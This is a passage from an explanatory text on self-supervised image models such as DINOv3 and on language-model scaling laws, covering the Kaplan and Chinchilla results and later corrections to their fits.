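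SEER's features were much weaker without fine-tuning. Goyal and colleagues trained a smaller network by the same method and compared it with one of the same design trained on hashtags. After fine-tuning, the hashtag network scored 82.6% and the self-supervised network 81.6%. With both networks frozen, the hashtag network scored 81.6% and the self-supervised network about 65%. They attribute this larger gap to the training images, because hashtags had been used to select images that matched ImageNet's categories, while the self-supervised network was trained on a random sample from Instagram.

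Oquab and colleagues therefore selected their pictures, but without using labels or captions. They started with 1.2 billion unique web images and existing research collections, including ImageNet, photographs of landmarks and several sets of closely related categories. They used a self-supervised network to convert every image into features, removed near-duplicates, and searched the web images for those closest to each image in the research collections, typically taking four. DINOv2, trained on the resulting 142 million pictures, reached 87.3% on a linear probe and was the first self-supervised model to match or beat open versions of CLIP, which learns from captions, on a range of tasks.

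The best test of curation comes from Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*. They had about 17 billion Instagram pictures to choose from and compared several ways of choosing. One was DINOv2's search for similar images. Another grouped pictures into nested clusters and sampled evenly across them, so that very common subjects such as selfies would not crowd out rare ones. The team trained a model on each selection for the same number of steps and tested it with its features frozen:

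| Training pictures | ImageNet (linear probe) | Plant and animal species | Finding the same Paris landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Even sampling across clusters | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Similar to research collections | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Final DINOv3 mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Curation barely changed the ImageNet score but made a large difference on the other two tests. Searching for pictures like those in the research collections may help partly because the tests resemble those collections. But sampling evenly, without searching for such pictures, raised the species score by 11 points, so balance also helps on its own.

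The final mixture combined a balanced set of 1.689 billion pictures with the results of the similarity search and several public datasets. One training step in ten used pictures from ImageNet alone, without their labels.

### When longer training spoils the details

An image model of this kind produces one list of features for the whole picture, which is used to classify it, and one for each patch. The patch features, often called dense features, are used to outline objects or estimate distance. When Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3's main model, which has 6.7 billion parameters, classification kept improving throughout, but the ability to outline objects declined after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level.

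Maps of the similarity between patches showed that at 200,000 training steps, a patch resembled the other patches of the same object. By 600,000 steps, it also resembled many unrelated patches, and patch features had become more like the summary of the whole image. Earlier teams had seen the same decline in DINOv2 and in Web-DINO, a model of similar size to DINOv3. The decline appears in long training runs with models above about 300 million parameters.

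The team's remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the network as a reference. Let X_S be a table with one row of features for each patch, taken from the student and scaled so that every row has length 1. Let X_G be the same table from the earlier network. The added loss is

$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \left\| X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \right\|_F^2$$

Each product is a Gram matrix, which lists the similarity between every pair of patches, and the loss adds up the squared differences between the two matrices. Suppose two patches of a dog's coat had a similarity of 0.8 in the earlier network, and each had a similarity of 0.1 to the grass. The student's features can change as long as these similarities stay about the same, so it can keep improving at classification without losing the boundary between dog and grass.

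Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after a million training steps, and dense features improved within the next 10,000. The score on ADE20k, which tests how well a model labels every part of a scene, rose from 50.3 to 53.6. It reached 55.7 when the earlier network processed the images at twice the resolution. ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. The earlier network has to come from early in training. Using a version from step one million made results worse because its patch features had already degraded.

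This repair was necessary because developers want one image model to do several things well, and its training loss did not guarantee that it would. The model's developers noticed the decline only because they tested segmentation during training. The run would have appeared to improve steadily if they had tracked only ImageNet accuracy.

### Comparing the models

| Model | Parameters | Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Test |
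|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR (2020) | 375 million | 1.28 million | 76.5% | linear probe |
| iGPT (2020) | 6.8 billion | ImageNet and web images | 72.0% | linear probe |
| SEER (2021) | 1.3 billion | 1 billion, random | 84.2% | fine-tuning |
| MAE (2021) | about 630 million | 1.28 million | 87.8% | fine-tuning |
| DINOv2 (2023) | 1.1 billion | 142 million, curated | 87.3% | linear probe |
| DINOv3 (2025) | 6.7 billion | 1.7 billion, curated | 88.4% | linear probe |

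Among these models, those with more parameters or more training images did not always perform better. MAE beat SEER with about one eight-hundredth as many distinct images, though it went through them 1,600 times and so processed about two billion in all. It also had the advantage of pre-training on the same dataset that supplied the test.

DINOv3 has six times as many parameters as DINOv2 and was trained on twelve times as many images, yet it gained only 1.1 points on ImageNet. The scale and the new recipe helped more on other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 79.0% on ObjectNet, which contains deliberately difficult photographs, and the score on ADE20k rose from 49.5 to 55.9. The best caption-trained model in the comparison scored 89.3% on ImageNet but only 38.9 on ADE20k. ImageNet scores are now close to their ceiling, so they are a poor measure of the value of a larger model. *UltraBench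 2* (2026) includes DINOv3 as a strong general-purpose baseline for ultrasound images.

### Is an unlabelled picture free of supervision?

Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that these models depend on people even though nobody labelled their training data. Some of that dependence comes from the pictures. Photographers choose a subject and usually centre it, and other people choose which pictures go into a dataset, so a network trains on objects that people have already picked out. Lao notes that an image search for "cup" returns mostly cups with the handle on the right.

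The training exercise adds further human choices. SimCLR and DINO both assume that two crops of a picture show the same thing, which is reasonable for a portrait of a dog but doubtful for a microscope slide or a crowded street. Treating mirror images as equivalent does no harm with pictures of cats, but it is wrong for road signs. Lao notes that DINO models scored lower on ImageNet when their training data grew to include more general scenes, and concludes that the exercise no longer suited the pictures. But ImageNet mostly contains pictures of single objects, so the scores could have fallen simply because the training data no longer resembled the test.

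Lao asks researchers to disclose how they selected their data and which alterations they used, but not to give up curation or pre-training. Lao agrees with critics that all machine learning involves human choices, but not that this makes the distinction empty. Researchers still need to state their choices, because otherwise a later method may get credit for something it inherited from a pre-trained model. Lao also rejects the objection that only performance matters, because good results on one kind of picture may not carry over to another if nobody knows what they depended on.

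The experiments support part of this argument. Pre-training improved MAE even without random alterations to the pictures, so that form of guidance is not essential, although the pictures still came from ImageNet. DINOv3's method reached 84.8% on ImageNet when trained on the raw pool, so most of its accuracy there did not depend on the developers' selection. But people had taken the pictures in that pool and chosen to post them. Language models also depend on human choices, since people wrote their training text and Reddit users' votes helped to select GPT-2's.

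Only some of the available pictures are useful for scaling. DINOv3's balanced set kept about a tenth of the pool. The program that sorted the pool used features from DINOv2, whose own training pictures came from a search based on research collections that people had assembled.

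## Measuring how language-model loss falls with size, data and compute

Between 2017 and 2020, teams at Baidu, MIT and OpenAI systematically varied model size and the amount of training data to measure their effect on error. They found that error falls as a power law as either increases, and the OpenAI team used its fitted curves to recommend how to allocate training compute.

### How a sweep works

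Suppose a team wants to know how much more text would improve a language model. A simple sweep has four steps:

1. Fix the recipe: the network design, the tokenizer, the source of the training text and the held-out text for measuring the loss.
2. Train models on, say, 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion tokens, making each one large enough that its size doesn't hold it back.
3. Plot loss against data on two logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. For a power law $L = Ax^{-b}$, the slope of the line is −b and its height gives A.
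4. Use the line to predict the loss at 64 billion tokens, then train that model and compare.

The held-out run in step 4 matters because a curve with a few adjustable constants can pass close to almost any smooth set of points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, also recommends checking whether the differences between the measured losses and the fitted line form a pattern. If the losses lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, the true relationship is probably not a straight line. The smallest and largest runs need the most care, since one badly tuned run at either end tilts the whole line. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that errors there distort an extrapolation the most.

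Changing only one factor is difficult. The best learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, differs between small and large models. Using the same rate for every model puts some at a disadvantage, and tuning it for each model is fair only if the search is equally thorough at every size.

### Power laws in four fields

The Baidu team, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tuned as it went. It shuffled each training set and cut it into portions that roughly doubled in size, starting from a small fraction of the whole. On each portion it trained networks of many sizes and kept the one with the lowest error on a fixed set of test examples. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time on graphics chips. In every field, error fell as a power of the amount of data:

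| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Fall when data doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, words | cross-entropy | 0.066 | 4% |
| Language modelling, characters | cross-entropy | 0.094 | 6% |
| German-to-English translation | share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | 8% |
| Speech recognition | share of characters wrong | 0.299 | 19% |
| Image classification | cross-entropy | 0.350 | 22% |

Language models improved most slowly with more data. At these rates, halving the cross-entropy would take about 7 times as much data for images and about 36,000 times as much for word-level language models. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and an exponent of 0.5 would halve the error with four times the data. Of the systems in the table, only the language models learned without labels or translations, so the study is better evidence about deep learning in general than about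 self-supervised pre-training.

Better network designs lowered the loss but did not make it fall faster as data grew. A word model with four layers did about 1.5% worse than one with two, yet both improved at the same rate with more data. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates, lowered the loss of the character models by about 5% and left that rate almost unchanged. If this holds generally, researchers can compare designs on small datasets, and a better design will lower the loss by the same percentage however much data they add later.

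The power law held over only part of the range of training-set sizes. With fewer than about 25 labelled photographs per category, the image networks did no better than guessing. A network of fixed size also stopped improving once the training set was large enough. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. Hestness and colleagues expected every curve to flatten eventually at an irreducible error, but they saw this only in toy problems.

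The team's largest runs often had a higher loss than the straight-line trend predicted. The team took this as a sign of poor tuning, which was reasonable because large models are harder to train. They searched further and usually closed much of the gap by raising the batch size (the amount of data in each training step) and the learning rate. But because they used the line to judge which runs needed more tuning, it was partly an assumption that guided the experiments as well as a result.

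### One formula for size and data

A company planning a larger model needs to know what happens when size and data change together. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, trained between 42 and 49 combinations of model size and data on each of nine datasets, six of images and three of text. They kept the learning rate and similar settings fixed. With N for parameters and D for the amount of data, the core of their formula is

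$$E(N, D) = aD^{-\alpha} + bN^{-\beta} + c$$

With unlimited data, the first term vanishes and model size limits performance, while the amount of data limits a model of unlimited size. The constant c is the error that remains however large the model and dataset are. This formula leaves out an adjustment for models so small that their predictions are no better than guessing.

Rosenfeld and colleagues then tested whether the formula could predict the results of larger runs. They fitted it only to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full model's parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the data. The average prediction error was 4.5% on ImageNet and 0.5% on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, though overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in these averages. These predictions were much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit alone, but the largest language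 model had only 41 million parameters, about a third as many as the first GPT.

### Three laws for language models

Kaplan and colleagues applied the method to transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained on 96 gigabytes of web pages, an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text, and most runs lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each. They found a separate law for each quantity:

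$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

C is in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each law applies when the other quantities do not limit the model. For the size law, the team trained models on all the text until they had almost stopped improving. For the data law, it trained one network of about 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller subsets of the text, stopping each run when the test loss no longer fell. For the compute law, it used the best model size at each budget. The trends cover about six orders of magnitude in N and eight in C but only a little over two in D, so the data law has the least support. The team also tried logarithmic curves, which fitted visibly worse.

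Doubling a model's parameters multiplies its predicted loss by 2 to the power −0.076, or about 0.95, a fall of 5%. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 nats per token for 1.5 billion parameters and 2.18 for 3 billion. Repeated runs of the same model differed by about 0.02 to 0.05 nats, so the 0.12-nat drop from a single doubling is large enough to detect.

Under the law for compute, each 5% reduction in loss takes about 2.8 times as much computation. If a training run costs $1 million, a run with 5% less loss costs $2.8 million, and a run after five such reductions costs about $170 million. The reductions also shrink in absolute terms. Starting from a loss of 2.30 nats, the first removes 0.12 nats and the tenth removes 0.07.

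The exponent of 0.050 includes a correction. Kaplan and colleagues used one batch size for nearly all their runs, which wasted computation in some of them, and the uncorrected results gave 0.057. They recalculated how much compute each run would have needed with small enough batches and recommended the corrected figure for predictions. This small change in the exponent greatly changes the predicted compute. Halving the loss would take a million times the compute with an exponent of 0.050, but about 190,000 times with 0.057.

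Among transformers with at least two layers and no extreme proportions, shape affected loss far less than size. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, the shape of GPT-2. The type of network still mattered. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order, predicted words near the start of a passage as well as transformers of the same size, but fell behind on later words because they made poorer use of the long context.

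The models were all trained on the same collection of web pages, but they also improved on other kinds of text. Their loss on books and Wikipedia was higher than on web pages by a roughly constant amount, and fell in parallel.

### The case for very large models

Larger models needed less text to reach a given loss. Between the smallest model and a very large one, the number of tokens needed differed by a factor of almost 100. Kaplan and colleagues described training with another formula:

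$$L(N, S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size, and N_c and S_c are constants. The first term is the loss a model of that size would reach with unlimited training, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. Doubling the steps cuts the second term by about 41%, whereas doubling the size cuts the first by only 5%. The extra loss therefore shrinks quickly, and further training then does little for a small model.

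Researchers normally trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. According to the formula, the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute comes from training a larger model and stopping while its loss is still about 10% above the limit it would approach with further training. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of its limit, this reaches the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters, about an eighth of the training steps and 65% less compute.

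As budgets grow, the best sizes follow

$$N \propto C^{0.73} \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". By their estimates, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. With a thousand times the compute, the model should be about 155 times larger and the text about 6.5 times as much. Most of the additional text should go into larger batches, which many processors can handle at once, so the number of training steps hardly rises.

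They also calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Developers therefore lose little by missing the best size, but it is also harder to measure. When losses barely differ across a wide range of sizes, small flaws in the training runs can shift the apparent optimum a long way.

OpenAI soon put the idea into practice. Everyone who wrote the scaling study also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which appeared four months later. Brown and colleagues built a model ten times larger than any earlier dense language model and trained it on 1.7 tokens per parameter. A year earlier, RoBERTa had processed about 6,000 per parameter, counting repeats. For the compute that GPT-3 used, Kaplan and colleagues' fit gives an even larger best size, at least 300 billion parameters compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and correspondingly less text.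 Later experiments showed that the fit gave too little weight to data, and *scaling laws*, a set of University of Maryland lecture slides, traces the error to the use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length.

### Beyond the largest run

Kaplan and colleagues had seen no sign of deviation from the trends, but they had no theory of why the laws held, and wrote that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in their sweep, so building it was a bet that the trends would continue at that scale.

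Kaplan and colleagues' equations implied that their scaling laws couldn't hold forever. They found that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text to avoid memorising its training data, but their advice for using a compute budget gives it only about 2.2 times as much. At large enough budgets, the law for compute therefore predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows with that amount of text. The two laws cross at about 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten in either direction, so at least one must fail by then. Kaplan and colleagues described this point as many orders of magnitude away. By the 6ND estimate, GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop-days, roughly a third of the compute at the crossing point.

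Predictions also depend on which equation researchers fit. In the formula from Rosenfeld and colleagues, size and data contribute separately, so enlarging the model lowers the error by the same amount however much data it has. The joint formula that Kaplan and colleagues used ties the two together. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared these ideas using

$$L(N, D) = c + \left(aD^{-\alpha} + bN^{-\beta}\right)^{k}$$

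Size and data contribute separately when k is 1 and are linked at any other value. The team at Meta fitted both versions to the same runs and predicted the loss of three models trained with about ten times the compute of the largest run in the sweep. The average error was 5.2% for the version with separate contributions and 0.7% for the linked version. An error of 5% is as large as the drop in loss that Kaplan and colleagues' law predicts from doubling a model's size. Linking size and data doesn't always help much, though. On another team's larger collection of runs, it reduced the error on the models furthest from the fitted runs only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

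Extrapolating over a longer range can work well. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a law to small models of particle collisions, then trained five larger ones, the largest with 113 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. The losses of all five were within 1% of the predictions. But the uncertainty grows each time the scale is multiplied further, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates with simulated runs. That calculation assumes that the law still holds at larger scales, so it leaves out the risk that the loss departs from the fitted curve.

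A sweep also tests only one training setup. The constants in Kaplan and colleagues' laws depend on the tokenizer, and the exponents come from one collection of web pages. Kaplan and colleagues tested few ways of preventing memorisation and warned that they might have missed a setting that affects the exponents. They didn't know which of their findings were specific to language, although members of the same group reported similar curves for images and video later that year. A developer who changes the training text or the optimiser may therefore need a new sweep. Earlier sweeps are often hard to reuse. Li and colleagues surveyed more than 50 scaling studies and found that 45 fitted a power law, but most left out details that another team would need to reproduce the result.

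## Dividing a compute budget between model size and data

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models, and for two years most large developers did. By early 2022 the largest dense language model had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but its developers had trained it on only 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), from Google's DeepMind, concluded that such models were far too large for their data. It found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, which at the budgets of the time meant about 20 tokens per parameter. Later studies confirmed this result, corrected one of the calculations behind it and explained why Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer. Many developers now train on far more than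 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run.

### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They wanted the exponents a and b in

$$N_{opt} \propto C^{a} \qquad D_{opt} \propto C^{b}$$

where N_opt and D_opt are the model size and number of tokens that give the lowest loss for compute C. They estimated the exponents in three ways.

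One method uses whole training curves. The team trained models of each size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. At each of 1,500 compute levels, it picked the run with the lowest loss. The model sizes and token counts of these runs both grew as the square root of compute, so the exponents a and b were both 0.50.

An IsoFLOP sweep holds compute fixed and varies model size. With 10²¹ operations, a model with 1 billion parameters can process about 167 billion tokens, one with 3 billion about 56 billion, and one with 10 billion about 17 billion. The smallest model can't make full use of its data and the largest gets too little, so loss plotted against model size forms a valley. Hoffmann and colleagues ran sweeps for nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. They fitted a parabola to each valley to find its lowest point, then fitted a power law to the nine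 best sizes. This gave exponents of 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for data. Similar sweeps gave size exponents of 0.50 on the web pages of C4 and 0.53 on computer code.

The team also fitted a single formula to the final losses of all its runs:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The third method in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" models the loss as A/N^α + B/D^β + E, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss. This formula has the same core as the one from Rosenfeld and colleagues. According to the fit, the optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.46, and the optimal amount of data grows as compute to the power 0.54.

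All three estimates are far from Kaplan and colleagues' exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for data. With ten times the compute, equal exponents make both the model and the text 3.2 times larger, while Kaplan and colleagues' exponents make the model 5.4 times larger and the text 1.9 times larger.

### Deriving the optimum

The formula gives the best split directly. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer who chooses N has also chosen D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves the loss as a function of N alone:

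$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens, so moving compute from one to the other gains nothing. Solving for N and D gives

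$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}} \qquad D_{opt} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}} \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. If β is smaller than α, the data term shrinks more slowly, so a larger share of the budget should go to data as the budget grows.

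The derivation also holds for the linked formula that Videau and colleagues proposed, which raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power k. Any split that minimises the sum also minimises its k-th power, so the equations for the optimum keep the same form. The fitted constants may differ, and so may the recommended sizes.

### An error in the published fit

The three methods agreed less closely than their exponents suggest. DeepMind's previous large model, Gopher, took about 5.76 × 10²³ operations to train. For that budget, the training curves pointed to a model of 67 billion parameters, but the fitted formula gave 40 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to a slight bend in the trend at large budgets, which the formula weighted more heavily.

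Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found a simpler explanation. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered it from a chart in the paper. Each dot's position gave the size and compute of a run, and its colour gave the loss. They refitted the formula to 240 runs, leaving out five with extremely little text for their size:

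| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Best size for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | 40 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 72 billion |

The original fit was wrong because the program that searched for the best constants stopped too early. It averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made each improvement too small for the search to continue. A lead researcher at DeepMind confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens.

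The published margins of error were suspiciously narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02.

The correction strengthened the main conclusion. The published formula implied 60 to 70 tokens per parameter at this scale, while the corrected one gives about 20, in line with the other two methods. But other researchers had already used the published constants, including in studies of how to balance the cost of training against the cost of use. The correction also shows how uncertain the irreducible loss is. Two fits to largely the same runs gave 1.69 and 1.82 nats. That difference is nearly as large as the total reduction in loss that, under the corrected formula, further scaling could achieve for a model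 the size of DeepMind's.

### Chinchilla and Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher. The size follows from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². For 5.76 × 10²³ operations,

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{5.76 \times 10^{23}}{120}} \approx 69 \text{ billion} \qquad D = 20N \approx 1.4 \text{ trillion}$$

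Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

By the 6ND estimate, training GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³ operations, enough to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. OpenAI instead trained a model more than three times as large on less than a third as much text. DeepMind estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters should be trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which would take more than ten times GPT-3's compute.

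In the table below, MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, BIG-bench is a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, and Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google.

| | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 1.1 | 20 |
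| MMLU | 43.9% | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | not given | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| LAMBADA | 76.2% | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 29.9% | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| TriviaQA, 64 examples | 71.2% | 61.3% | 72.3% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its average was also higher than the 63.4% that forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023, more than a year later. It predicted text better than Gopher in every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test documents. Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to that result because Chinchilla's training text was more than four times as large as Gopher's, and so more likely to include some of the test documents.

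By the corrected formula, limited size accounts for 0.05 nats of Gopher's loss and limited data for 0.13. For Chinchilla, both figures are about 0.08. The total loss falls only from 2.00 to 1.97 nats, but by the same formula a well-divided budget could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

Part of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher came from other changes. Its developers used a newer optimiser, AdamW, and stored a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a test with 680 million parameters, these changes alone lowered the loss. The two models also used slightly different tokenizers and mixtures of text. In a smaller experiment that gives a cleaner comparison, the team trained two models with 10²¹ operations each. One had 2.8 billion parameters, about the size the team's own analysis recommended, and the other had 4.7 billion, about the size Kaplan and colleagues'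 analysis recommended. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every run, so when they measured the loss partway through, the rate was still high and the loss was worse than in a run planned to end there. This made short training look less effective than it is. The University of Maryland slides give the same explanation, but two later studies found that it accounts for little of the difference.

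Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the disagreement between the two laws to the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Their count left out the embedding table, which converts tokens into lists of numbers and can hold most of a small model's parameters but only a small share of a large one's. Pearce and Song estimate that, in DeepMind's family of models, a network with 1 million other parameters has nearly 5 million in its table, while one with 1.5 billion has only about 54 million. The larger model is therefore about 270 times the size of the smaller one by the full count, but 1,500 times its size when the table is left out. As a result, leaving out the table makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

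Pearce and Song tested this by using DeepMind's formula to simulate the training of 20 models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. When they analysed the simulated curves without the embedding parameters, the size exponent was 0.78 with Epoch's constants and 0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. For these, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching to DeepMind's practice of matching the learning-rate schedule to each run raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested that it would lower it.

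Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the experiments at close to their original scale. They analysed more than 900 training runs of models with 5 to 901 million parameters. They began with a procedure close to that of Kaplan and colleagues and corrected one part at a time. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages:

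| Procedure | Size exponent | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| As in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the last layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Schedule matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned optimiser settings, constant learning rate | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the compute this layer uses, so they underestimated total compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

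The warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate climbs to its full value, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens in every run. For the smallest budgets, this was at least as long as the best training run, so small models needed extra text just to get past it. That raised the apparent need for data at small budgets, so the need seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues made the warm-up proportional to model size.

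The tuned settings were the learning rate, the batch size and one parameter of the AdamW optimiser. With the half-million-token batches that Kaplan and colleagues used, the best runs for small models lasted only a few hundred steps.

Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run reduced the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the runs in the last row reached 0.50 without lowering the learning rate during training. Lowering it still reduces the loss, and by more in larger runs, but it hardly affects the best model size for a given budget.

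The starting exponent of 0.84 is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues got 0.73 by correcting an initial measurement of 0.88 for their oversized batches. When Porian and colleagues used tuned settings but left the other two problems in place, they got 0.72. Pearce and Song reached about the same figure from parameter counting alone, but their own training runs used about a thousandth of the compute and they did not examine the warm-up. Porian and colleagues' account is therefore better supported. However, they tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might have biased the result towards that ratio. Their analysis suggests that the effect was small, and the same settings gave 0.52 on a second text dataset that they had not used for tuning.

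All of these problems shrink as models grow, so Kaplan and colleagues' errors were concentrated at the small-model end of their line. These errors changed the line's slope and misled anyone who extended it to larger models, as GPT-3's developers did.

Parameter counting also helps explain why the two studies disagreed about how fast loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues got their uncorrected exponent of 0.057 by fitting a straight line, which assumes no irreducible loss, or floor. DeepMind's formula, with Epoch's constants, gives an exponent of 0.178 for the part of the loss above the floor. When Pearce and Song fitted a line without a floor to their simulated small models, they got 0.069, close to Kaplan and colleagues' figure. The two laws give very different predictions at larger scales. For a model like Chinchilla, the corrected formula predicts that ten times the compute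 would remove about a third of the 0.16 nats above the floor, reducing the total loss by less than 3%. Kaplan and colleagues' law predicts a reduction of 11%.

### How much the fitting choices matter

Outside researchers took two years to sort out these discrepancies, partly because neither team had published its raw results. Li and colleagues found that such omissions are common. Of the 51 scaling papers they surveyed, 28 described how the curve was fitted, 19 came with analysis code, and 17 provided the models or their scores. Li and colleagues did not try to rerun the experiments, so their survey does not show that the papers' results are wrong.

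Li and colleagues also fitted DeepMind's formula repeatedly to their own models and to data from Epoch and from Porian and colleagues, changing one choice each time. When they used only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the best ratio according to the fitted formula was below 18 for budgets above 10²² operations. When they used only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. A set of runs can therefore miss the best ratio if it doesn't include ratios on both sides of it. The starting point of the search for the formula's constants also mattered. On Epoch's data, a search that started from DeepMind's published constants ended almost at the same values, although a wider search found a better fit. The joint formula from Kaplan and colleagues gave the worst results, consistently implying that the best amount of training data was a single token.

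IsoFLOP sweeps avoid some of these problems because they need no general formula for the loss. However, they fit a symmetrical parabola to the losses at each compute budget, and the real curve may be steeper on one side. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a source of systematic error, along with sweeps whose model sizes are not centred on the lowest point.

The best ratio may also depend on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues note that DeepSeek found that cleaner data favoured larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. Porian and colleagues got a result much closer to DeepMind's on one of the datasets DeepSeek used, and they suspect that DeepSeek's runs had repeated some of the text. The evidence for growing model size and data at roughly the same rate is strong, since several teams have found it with different data and methods, but the figure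 of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb.

### Training past the optimum

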